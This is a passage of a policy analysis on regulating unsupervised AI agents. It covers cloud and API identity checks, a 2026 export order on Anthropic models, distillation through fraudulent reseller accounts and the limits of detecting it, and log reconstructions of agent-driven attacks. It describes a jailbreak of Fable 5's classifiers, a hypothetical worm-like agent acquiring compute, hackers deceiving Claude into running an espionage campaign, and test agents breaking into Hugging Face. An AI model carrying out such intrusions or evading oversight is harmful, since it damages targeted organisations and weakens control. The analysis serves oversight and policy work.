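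Some commenters asked how the rule would fit with European and Californian data protection law. The department replied only that those laws either didn't protect the information or allowed its collection. Heim and colleagues note that critics considered the check on all foreign customers ineffective against hacking, bad for privacy and harmful to American competitiveness, and they don't defend it. Their proposal covers only the largest users of computing, which are companies rather than individuals, and they argue that this avoids most of the burden and much of the conflict with privacy law.

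This is a good answer to the problem Heim and colleagues address. But most agents belong to small customers, and the rule would reach some of those customers through the broad check that Heim and colleagues leave aside.

### Which agents the rule would have reached

The proposed rule covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". A rented server clearly qualifies. Access to a model through an API probably doesn't, because the customer sends text to a model that the provider has already chosen and set up. This is uncertain because the Department of Commerce also wrote that the definition included every service in which a customer pays for access to hardware that someone else controls. It gave the example of services that translate website names into network addresses, whose customers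 hardly run their own software either. The department asked for comments on where the boundary should be.

The table applies the rule to six ways of running an agent. "Foreign" here means foreign and outside the United States.

| Deployment | Identity verified? | Training report? |
|---|---|---|
| An American runs an agent on a rented American server | No, once the company has established that the owner is American | No |
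| A foreign owner runs the agent's software on a laptop and calls an American model through an API | Probably not | No |
| A foreign owner runs the agent's software on a rented American server and calls a model elsewhere | Yes, by the cloud company | No |
| A foreign owner rents American chips and runs an open-weight model on them | Yes, by the cloud company | Only if the owner also trains a model that meets the technical conditions |
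| A foreign user subscribes to an American agent app that runs in an American cloud | Probably not, because the cloud company's customer is the app's owner | No |
| A foreign owner rents a server abroad from a foreign company that owns its machines | No | No |

Running one of these agents would not by itself trigger a training report, because the reports cover only how models are trained. Even the identity check would apply to only a few of the agents, and it would treat two identical agents differently because their owners live in different countries.

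The third row is the most promising. An owner who wants an agent to run day and night may prefer a rented server to a laptop. The cloud company would then have the owner's verified name but would not know that the server ran an agent. The inference provider might not know who the owner was, but it would receive the agent's requests and could record the network address they came from. An investigator with a reason to look into the agent could get the address from the provider, then normally learn from the cloud company which customer had been using it. This would work only after somebody had noticed the agent, and the owner could avoid being identified by moving the software to a server abroad.

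Egan and Heim also mention a different case, in which the customer is itself an AI agent, such as a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power, perhaps to run copies of itself. They want cloud companies to verify that whoever opens an account is a legitimate legal entity. An identity check suits this problem well because the company would only need to refuse applicants with no person or organisation behind them, without judging how much supervision an agent had. The proposed rule would have helped somewhat, but an agent could claim to be American, present a stolen identity or avoid the check on new accounts by using one its owner had already opened.

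### What would have to change

A version of the rule aimed at agents would have to cover inference providers explicitly, and American customers as well as foreign ones. Covering Americans would probably require a new law, because both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president respond to threats that come at least substantially from abroad. An American who leaves an agent running unsupervised in the United States is not such a threat. Even for training, Biden's order relied on domestic developers to report their own large runs, and Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies check those reports.

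The new rule would also need a trigger other than hacking or training. Heim and colleagues suggest four factors regulators might use for deployed systems: whether a system uses customer data such as voices or images, how widely it is deployed, how much access it has to the outside world, and whether it can act "with limited direct supervision". A ban on unsupervised agents would target almost exactly the last factor. But of the four, a cloud company can measure only how widely a system is deployed with much confidence. It can also measure internet traffic, but any service that answers users' requests produces plenty of that.

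More monitoring by cloud companies would help in some cases. Heim and colleagues describe a process in which customers who rent large amounts of hardware declare what it is for, and software compares the declaration with the pattern of use. If the two don't match, or the result is unclear, the company investigates further. This might expose a customer who claims to be training a model but is running thousands of agents, though it wouldn't show whether anyone was supervising them. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that surges of inference would stand out, so even a large operator of agents would be harder to find than a large training run.

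Inspecting a customer's work would provide better evidence, but cloud companies normally can't do it. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible but consider it currently impossible to block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They see some promise in confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to let customers prove facts about their software without revealing the rest. An agent's owner might use it to prove that the software asks for approval before every payment, but the proof wouldn't show that a person gave the approval, since another program could give it. These methods had not been fully tested in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

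The burden of the rule would depend on how many people it covered. The Department of Commerce estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and storing the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. At that rate, an inference provider with a million customers to check would need about 333,000 hours of work, or roughly 170 full-time employees for a year. Automated checks would reduce this considerably, but the provider would still have to collect identity documents or similar evidence from a million people, most of whom have never run an agent.

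## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals, and identity checks for AI users

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had planned to give cloud companies up to a year to prepare for the identity checks it proposed in 2024, but this order took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone.

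### From the order to the return of the models

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both are versions of the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners who defend important software.

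The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some of its own older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane.

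In its letter, the government gave a different reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users abroad would obtain or deploy the models. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. According to the Miami Herald, the letter also threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply.

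Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. In its post of 30 June, it explained that a ban on foreigners meant shutting out Americans too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic opposed the order and had some interest in showing how disruptive it was, but the claim fits what providers normally know about their users.

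Two weeks after the order, Lutnick made an exception that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exception also covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*). This made the rule much easier to follow, because Anthropic could compare its customer accounts with the list without checking each user's nationality.

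The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

### The conditions for lifting the order

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick described three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and inform the government of any malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

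The commitment to report malicious activity resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions, but it is much vaguer. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments have not been disclosed. The letter also contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee that Anthropic would get notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic says it has promised to notify officials of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" and to show them its threat reports before publishing them. This seems to mean reporting on methods more than on individual customers, though it is unclear from the public terms whether Anthropic would have to name the person behind an account. The duty would probably not cover someone whose only offence was leaving an agent unsupervised. It also applies only to Anthropic, so a customer could avoid it by using a competitor's model.

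None of the reported commitments requires Anthropic to find out its users' nationality. During the 18 days, Anthropic instead changed its content filter, training a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government withdrew its rule about who could use the model once Anthropic had improved its control over what the model would do. A classifier could solve the problem because the jailbreak produced a recognisable kind of request, but running an AI without supervision doesn't produce one.

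Before the order, Anthropic had also started requiring customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and misuse. The company said this policy had "real costs for us with customers", which suggests that some customers care a good deal about not having their data stored.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department issued the order under export control law, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is unclear whether that law applies. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Fable 5 users receive answers to prompts and never see the model's parameters, design or source code. In earlier guidance, the department said that potential access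 to a technology is not a release, and it classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

The department's best reply may be that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export either. A company that sued the government on 23 June made a similar argument, but the department lifted the order a week later.

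The procedure was also unusually fast. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Reviewers might have asked whether Anthropic could separate foreigners from Americans at all.

### What checking nationality would require

According to the Harvard Law Review, the order's definition of foreign nationals covers roughly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. Unlike the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, the order applied regardless of where people were, so it covered a German student in Ohio on a temporary visa but not an American on holiday in Berlin. The table shows why the evidence a provider might have, or could ask for, is a poor way to tell whether a user is a foreign national.

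| Evidence | What it shows | Weakness under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Location didn't matter |
| Payment card | The issuing bank and a billing address | Foreigners living in the US often have American cards |
| US driving licence | Name, age and address | Foreigners living in the US can get one |
| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | The holder may also be a US citizen or have a green card |
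| US passport or green card | That the holder isn't foreign | Many Americans have neither, and someone else may use the account |
| Employer's registration | Whether the company is American | Its foreign employees still counted as foreign |

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed each of them to show a US passport, a green card or similar proof of status. So the people the order allowed to use the models would have had to do most of the paperwork. Anthropic would also have needed the companies that resell its models or build apps on them to check their own users' documents and pass on the results.

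Anthropic said the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and it estimates that its existing identity check usually takes under five minutes. If 200 million people each spent five minutes on the check, they would spend about 17 million hours in total. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of them, two million people would need help from a human reviewer. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company couldn't check all its users' identities in an evening, or even in 18 days.

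A rule about companies is easier to follow than one about individuals. In November 2026 the department restricted remote access to large amounts of American computing power for customers located, headquartered or owned in China and certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether the customers of foreign data centres fall into this group, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. There are far fewer large computing customers than chatbot users, and a supplier can look up where a company is registered and who owns it, though a determined customer could hide behind a shell company.

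A ban on unsupervised agents would depend on a fact even harder for the provider to establish than nationality. Nationality is a stable legal status that most people can document, whereas whether someone is watching an agent can change from one minute to the next, and no authority certifies it. A provider that faced criminal penalties as soon as the ban took effect might respond as Anthropic did, by switching off tool use for all its customers. A workable law would have to set a standard of proof that providers can meet and give them time to prepare, as the 2024 proposal did.

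### The identity checks that AI companies already use

Anthropic already had a way to check documents when the order arrived. It introduced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026 and published a privacy policy covering them on 8 June, four days before the order, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. The order therefore can't have caused the policy, which took effect on 8 July, a week after the models returned.

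According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects both. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that, under the new policy, the data can include a facial geometry template. Such a template is a set of measurements that software can use to match a face to a photograph.

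It isn't entirely clear who has to verify their identity. A spokesperson told reporters that the policy applies to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and that it gives them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The help page describes a broader policy, under which users may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety measures. According to Anthropic's summary, the policy changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, not to its business plans or its developer platform, which an agent's owner is likely to use.

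Persona holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but promises not to copy them. Anthropic also sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them, but its help page doesn't give the period. On the same page, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are, but allows Persona to use it to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic will not give the data to marketers, but will disclose it when the law requires.

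OpenAI has a similar check for organisations that use its API. When the check was introduced in April 2025, someone at the organisation had to show government-issued ID to get access to some of OpenAI's more advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open many accounts. The check connects an account to a real person, though not necessarily to the one using the model.

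For the most capable models, companies choose their customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 before the government was involved, and the exception of 26 June worked in much the same way. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Vetted access relies on what a company knows about an organisation and its work, so the main record is a list of approved organisations. The government also received OpenAI's list. Feldman and colleagues' proposal for protein-design tools would bring a similar approach to biology, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists.

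### What identity checks cost users

Stored identity documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside customer support company. Users had sent in many of these images to appeal decisions about their age, which is close to the purpose Anthropic describes for its own checks. This kind of theft is harder to remedy than a stolen password, because replacing a passport takes weeks and people can't replace their faces.

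Keeping the documents at Persona separates them from users' conversations, which Anthropic holds, so a thief would have to break into both companies to get a user's passport and conversations. But Persona also checks identities for many other businesses, which makes it a more attractive target than any one of them. Some users also object to Persona itself. SC Media mentions criticism of its retention policies and of its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

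Some people with nothing to hide can't pass the check. Anthropic accepts physical photo documents from most countries, but it rejects digital driving licences, temporary paper documents, student cards and anything damaged or hard to read. Someone waiting to replace a lost licence may have no accepted document for several weeks, and a refugee may have none for much longer. Anthropic lets people who fail try again with another document and contact its staff if they still can't pass. This helps if a photograph was blurred, but not if the person has no accepted document.

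The check can also give a company information that it didn't set out to collect. In October 2026, Russian citizens reported that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they showed their passports. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes one man who uses Claude Code at work and lives on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He had paid for another month two days before he lost his account, straight after the check, and he said he received no explanation. Another man, who seems to have been in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, appealed without success.

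These reports come from the users themselves, and nobody has established why Anthropic blocked them. The man in New Zealand might have opened his account while he was still in Russia, and Anthropic lists creating an account in an unsupported country as a reason for a ban. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions other users who passed the identity check with Russian driving licences, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't ban all Russians. But a user who shows a passport and then loses an account without explanation can't tell whether the company objected to something he did or to his nationality. A law requiring identity checks could reduce this problem by also making companies give reasons for bans and hear appeals.

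Identity checks also take away anonymity, which matters most to people with good reason to hide who they are. An employee who wants to ask a model whether her company is breaking the law, or someone who wants to ask how to leave a violent partner, may hold back if the AI provider has their passport, even if nobody there ever reads the conversation. Subscribers lose less anonymity than people whose free accounts require only an email address, because the provider can usually trace subscribers through their payment cards already. The harm to both groups also depends on how long the provider stores their conversations, which is a separate privacy problem.

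### Checking everyone or only users of risky capabilities

The case for checking every user's identity is stronger for agents than for most other risks. An unsupervised agent may need only a model that can read email and fill in forms, which ordinary models do well. If companies check only the users of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a power station, the owner of that agent never has to give a name. Checking everyone would also make bans harder to evade and treat people equally. When a company checks only accounts that look suspicious, people who travel often or use a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address) may get more requests than others.

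A universal check might even have softened the June order. If Anthropic had known the legal status of every user, it could have cut off foreigners and left Americans connected. That might not have been better, since foreign users would have lost access either way, and a government might issue such orders more readily if they didn't inconvenience its own citizens.

Checks on risky capabilities involve far fewer people, so companies can make them much more thorough. A company that gives a hundred organisations access to a model like Mythos 5 can speak to each of them, learn what they plan to do and notice if their use changes. The organisations have a reason to cooperate because they get something valuable in return. Everyone else stays anonymous, and a breach exposes fewer people. Even the Cato Institute accepts checks of this kind.

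Limited checks also have drawbacks, mainly for people who aren't on the list. An independent security researcher may do the same work as a large company but lack the contacts to get approved. After the order, Axios reported that allies abroad had also lost tools they used for cyber defence, and the first exception was for organisations in the United States. When the government approves the list, it can also favour some companies over others. OpenAI agreed to the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but objected to making them permanent, writing that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

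The limited approach seems clearly better for capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. A single misuse could do enough harm to justify a thorough check, and a classifier can usually recognise the requests that need one. Neither approach works well for unsupervised agents. The limited check misses most of them, and the universal check collects documents from everyone without showing which accounts run an agent.

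One compromise would be to require identification only for unattended operation, such as a service that keeps an agent running on the provider's own machines. This would be fairly easy to enforce, since the provider would run the loop that keeps the agent going. But a customer could avoid the check by running the loop on a laptop and sending ordinary requests through the API. The main effect might be to move some customers to a service that the provider can't monitor.

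Another compromise is to ask for identification after something has gone wrong, as Anthropic says it does with flagged consumer accounts. Most users would never have to show a document, and those who did could defend themselves before losing access. This fits the enforcement Anthropic has asked for. In October 2026 it told California's governor that it opposed requiring "kill switches" that shut down an entire model, and that companies should instead disable a particular agent or cut off a particular customer, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company has a commercial interest in keeping its models online, but the June order illustrates what it wants to avoid, since hundreds of millions of people lost a model because of a rule aimed at some of them.

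Targeted enforcement is much weaker if the name on the account doesn't belong to the person using it. Someone who wants to hide can pay another person to pass the identity check, or buy access from a reseller who opened accounts fraudulently.

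## The reseller networks that reached Claude through 24,000 accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies had used such resellers for distillation, training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customer details did little to prevent this, and Anthropic detected the campaigns largely because the accounts resembled one another. A regulator might hope to find prohibited agents in the same way.

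### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three make models that compete with Claude. Their campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and the reasoning that agents need. AI companies commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic objects that these three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

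Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The three companies therefore went through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

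Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

### How well others have confirmed it

Anthropic made the attribution itself. It says it relied on IP addresses, request metadata and details of the infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It reports tracing DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matching metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and comparing the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. The announcement doesn't include the records behind these claims.

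Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the case. It used the announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back these competitors. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement is relevant to Anthropic's standing to complain, but not to whether the accounts were fraudulent.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the announcement. Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and the allegations an attempt to curb China's progress. His argument defends distillation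 in general but doesn't address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them.

The US government has backed the accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names the original three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. But its case against DeepSeek lists models and skills without describing the evidence, and part of it can't be right. It says GPT-5 was among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

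Outsiders could in principle test the accusation by examining the Chinese models for signs of Claude's influence, but this research has barely begun. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls its method, which compares how models behave, "a first step in that direction". Large-scale distillation probably took place, but Anthropic is still the only source for the figures for each company.

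### How the accounts got past identification

According to Anthropic, proxy services open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. The name and payment method the provider holds for each account then lead to an invented person or a victim of theft. After the February case, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most.

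In April, Anthropic also began asking some users for identity documents, but Alibaba's campaign ran from May to July. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the campaign's accounts faced a document check, so the campaign doesn't prove that these checks fail. Anthropic's systems can now trigger an identity check when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of operating from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that don't comply. The identity check therefore depends on pattern analysis to select the accounts.

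The volume per account was low enough to look normal. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, and an agent can make hundreds of requests on a single long task. In another case, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model. It spread them over 5,380 accounts, an average of about 56 requests each, or fewer than six a day. A volume limit low enough to flag those accounts would also flag most ordinary customers.

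Criminals can also use an account that someone else opened honestly. Each program that calls a model sends an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill, and anyone who steals the key can use the account. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, obtained companies' AI keys by breaking into those companies' software suppliers. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

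Better identity checks wouldn't have helped here, since the company that owned the key was a real customer. An investigator who relied on the account name would have started with the victim. The provider's best chance was to notice that the account's activity had changed from its usual pattern.

### What comparing accounts revealed

In one example Anthropic gives of the campaigns' prompts, the user tells Claude that it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with the reasoning set out in full. Any consulting firm might send this, so a reviewer who saw it once would have no reason to object. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

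The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, which suggested that one system was dividing the work between them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, a shift that thousands of unrelated customers would be very unlikely to make together so quickly.

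In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) tested how much this kind of comparison adds. Khilar took real conversations from a public log of chatbot use, treated each network address as an account, and planted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, with each account sending no more queries than an ordinary user. Methods that checked accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A method that searched for groups of accounts whose topics were unusual when taken together caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of the weeks set aside for testing, with false alarms in about 2%.

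The planted accounts made up 14–50% of those under observation, which made detection easier. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, no method was both reliable and sensitive, and at a large provider the share would usually be far smaller. One detector also raised a false alarm about 80% of the time when a group of accounts ran a standard maths test on the model, as a company might do before buying access. Khilar adds that if a campaign relays real users' requests, as Moonshot's did, it may be impossible to detect from the queries alone.

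Khilar also derives a limit on any detector of this kind. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a proportion π of weeks, and the detector may raise false alarms in at most a proportion α. The detector can then catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If false alarms are allowed in 1% of weeks and an honest lookalike appears in 10%, the detector will miss the campaign at least nine times out of ten.

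### How much carries over to a ban on unsupervised agents

The honest lookalike of an unsupervised agent is a supervised agent doing the same job. Supervised agents are always at work, so π is close to 1 and the limit falls to α. If their traffic were identical, a provider would flag prohibited agents no more often than lawful ones. In practice, supervision may leave some trace, such as a pause while a person reads, but the provider would have to tell the two apart by that trace alone.

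Volume makes distillation easier to detect. In the known cases, training a competitive model on another model's answers has taken millions of exchanges, although copying a narrow skill takes fewer. In Khilar's experiments, a very small model gained about ten percentage points on a school maths test from 3,000 answers. By contrast, an agent that answers one person's email can run on one account, so the provider has no second account to compare it with.

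Distillers also become easier to detect the longer they operate. Khilar shows that even a slight difference between a campaign and ordinary use eventually reveals the campaign, after about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D measures how far a week's traffic with the campaign differs from a week's traffic without it. For α = 1%, the numerator is about 4.6, so a D of 0.5 gives about nine weeks, and halving D doubles the wait. A method this slow could catch a campaign as long as Alibaba's, but it could miss an agent, which might finish its job in an afternoon.

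The table compares what the same signals reveal in the two cases.

| Signal | A distillation campaign | A single unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | Supposedly unrelated accounts have the same payer | Nothing, if the owner has one account |
| Coordinated timing | One system sends requests through many accounts | At most that software sends the requests, as with every agent |
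| Repeated prompts | Many accounts want the same narrow skill | Perhaps which app the owner uses, because an app's customers share its standing instructions |
| Request metadata | Links to a company's employees | Perhaps the owner's identity, once the provider suspects the account |
| Total volume | Millions of exchanges | An ordinary amount of use |

The method would work better against a business that ran thousands of unsupervised agents. If the business gave each agent its own account, the accounts would probably share a payer, similar timing and a set of instructions. The provider would then know which business to ask about supervision, though it couldn't tell from these similarities whether anyone was supervising the agents.

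After a complaint or an accident exposes one prohibited agent, pattern analysis could also help an investigator look for others run by the same operator, provided that they share the software that sends their requests. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tested a similar approach on simulated groups of linked accounts. Starting with a fifth of a group's members, the method ranked other accounts by the timing of their requests, against an hour of real traffic from a public inference platform with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. For several kinds of simulated group, a linked account ranked above an unrelated one in 94–100% of comparisons after 20 minutes of data.

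### Lawful resellers and apps

One simulated group in that experiment was an honest company that spread its work over several accounts, and the timing method found it as easily as the others. The method shows that accounts share machinery but not why they do. Khilar calculates that if honest groups outnumber campaigns ten to one, about nine in ten alarms from a search without prior suspicion will be for honest users. The real traffic also contained two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had received almost exactly equal numbers of requests. Khilar couldn't tell who ran them and notes that they may have been legitimate.

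Apps create the opposite problem because thousands of people may use one provider account. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and for traffic on the scale of a large business. A popular app would show both signs in its first week. If one of its users ran a prohibited agent, closing the app's account would cut off all its other users.

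Providers could reduce these errors by asking business customers to declare whether they resell access. There are far fewer resellers than users, so a provider could check each one thoroughly and compare its traffic with that of similar businesses. The check would have to cover ownership, as the 2024 proposal for cloud companies did. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes its purpose was to collect conversations for training.

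A law could also require resellers to identify their users, attach the user codes that OpenAI recommends but does not require, and answer investigators' questions. The provider could then compare users rather than accounts. For an autonomy ban, such downstream duties might matter more than any check by the provider, because the app is often the only place where a person approves an agent's actions. The law could require the app's maker to build in that approval and keep a record of it.

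The cost would fall on small companies. At the Commerce Department's estimate of 20 minutes per customer, checking 6,000 users would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one employee. A start-up might respond by accepting only corporate customers. There can also be several companies between the model provider and the user, since an app may buy from an aggregator (a service that offers many companies' models through one account). The agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure information about users, so the duties would have to apply to aggregators too.

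Dishonest resellers would promise to carry out the checks and then ignore them. Requiring the checks would still give the provider a reason to cut off resellers that failed an audit. The audit would need evidence other than the reseller's own records, because a reseller willing to invent account holders could also invent end users.

Requiring every intermediary to store full conversations could do real harm, because there would be many more copies to steal or sell. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save their users' conversations without permission, and some sell them to AI companies. Other conversations reached Claude because Chinese companies forwarded them without telling the users. These conversations contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, some of whom had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A duty to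 keep only identities, times and user codes would be safer, and would be enough to trace an account after an incident.

### Sharing data between companies

Each provider sees only part of a campaign that uses several companies' models. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The NSA, CISA and the FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity routinely. Later cases show how this could help. Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning about one network could expose several customers. The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) gave up on Claude Fable 5 because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

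The owner of a prohibited agent could switch providers in the same way after a ban. A shared list of banned customers would help only if the owner used the same verified identity with both providers, and it wouldn't help providers find the agent in the first place.

How much privacy customers lose depends on what the companies share. A list of network addresses and payment details belonging to a known proxy service reveals little about most people, though an innocent customer may use the same address as a fraudster. Following one person's agent across several providers would be much more intrusive. The companies would have to match identifiers for all their customers, since they couldn't know beforehand which customers mattered, and competitors would learn who bought from whom.

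Sharing bans would also spread mistakes. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records about 52,000 appeals against account bans between July and December 2025, of which the company upheld about 1,700 (roughly 3%). The appeals cover bans for every reason, and the percentage isn't an error rate, because some people with a good case never appeal and some reviews reach the wrong answer. But if other providers had copied the bans automatically, those 1,700 users could have lost several services at once. A sharing scheme would need to pass on successful appeals as quickly as bans, and give users one place to challenge an entry that all the companies relied on.

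## Two agent attacks reconstructed from provider logs

In 2025, hackers who were Anthropic customers used Claude to spy on companies and governments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

A provider could use its logs to prevent an attack by noticing the preparations, interrupt it while the agents are still working, or reconstruct it afterwards. In these two attacks, the logs were mostly useful for reconstruction.

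### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and says was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

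The hackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and told Claude that they worked for security firms. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The campaign might therefore have complied with a law that only required a person to approve an agent's most important steps, though the hacking was illegal regardless of how autonomous the agent was.

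| Date | Event |
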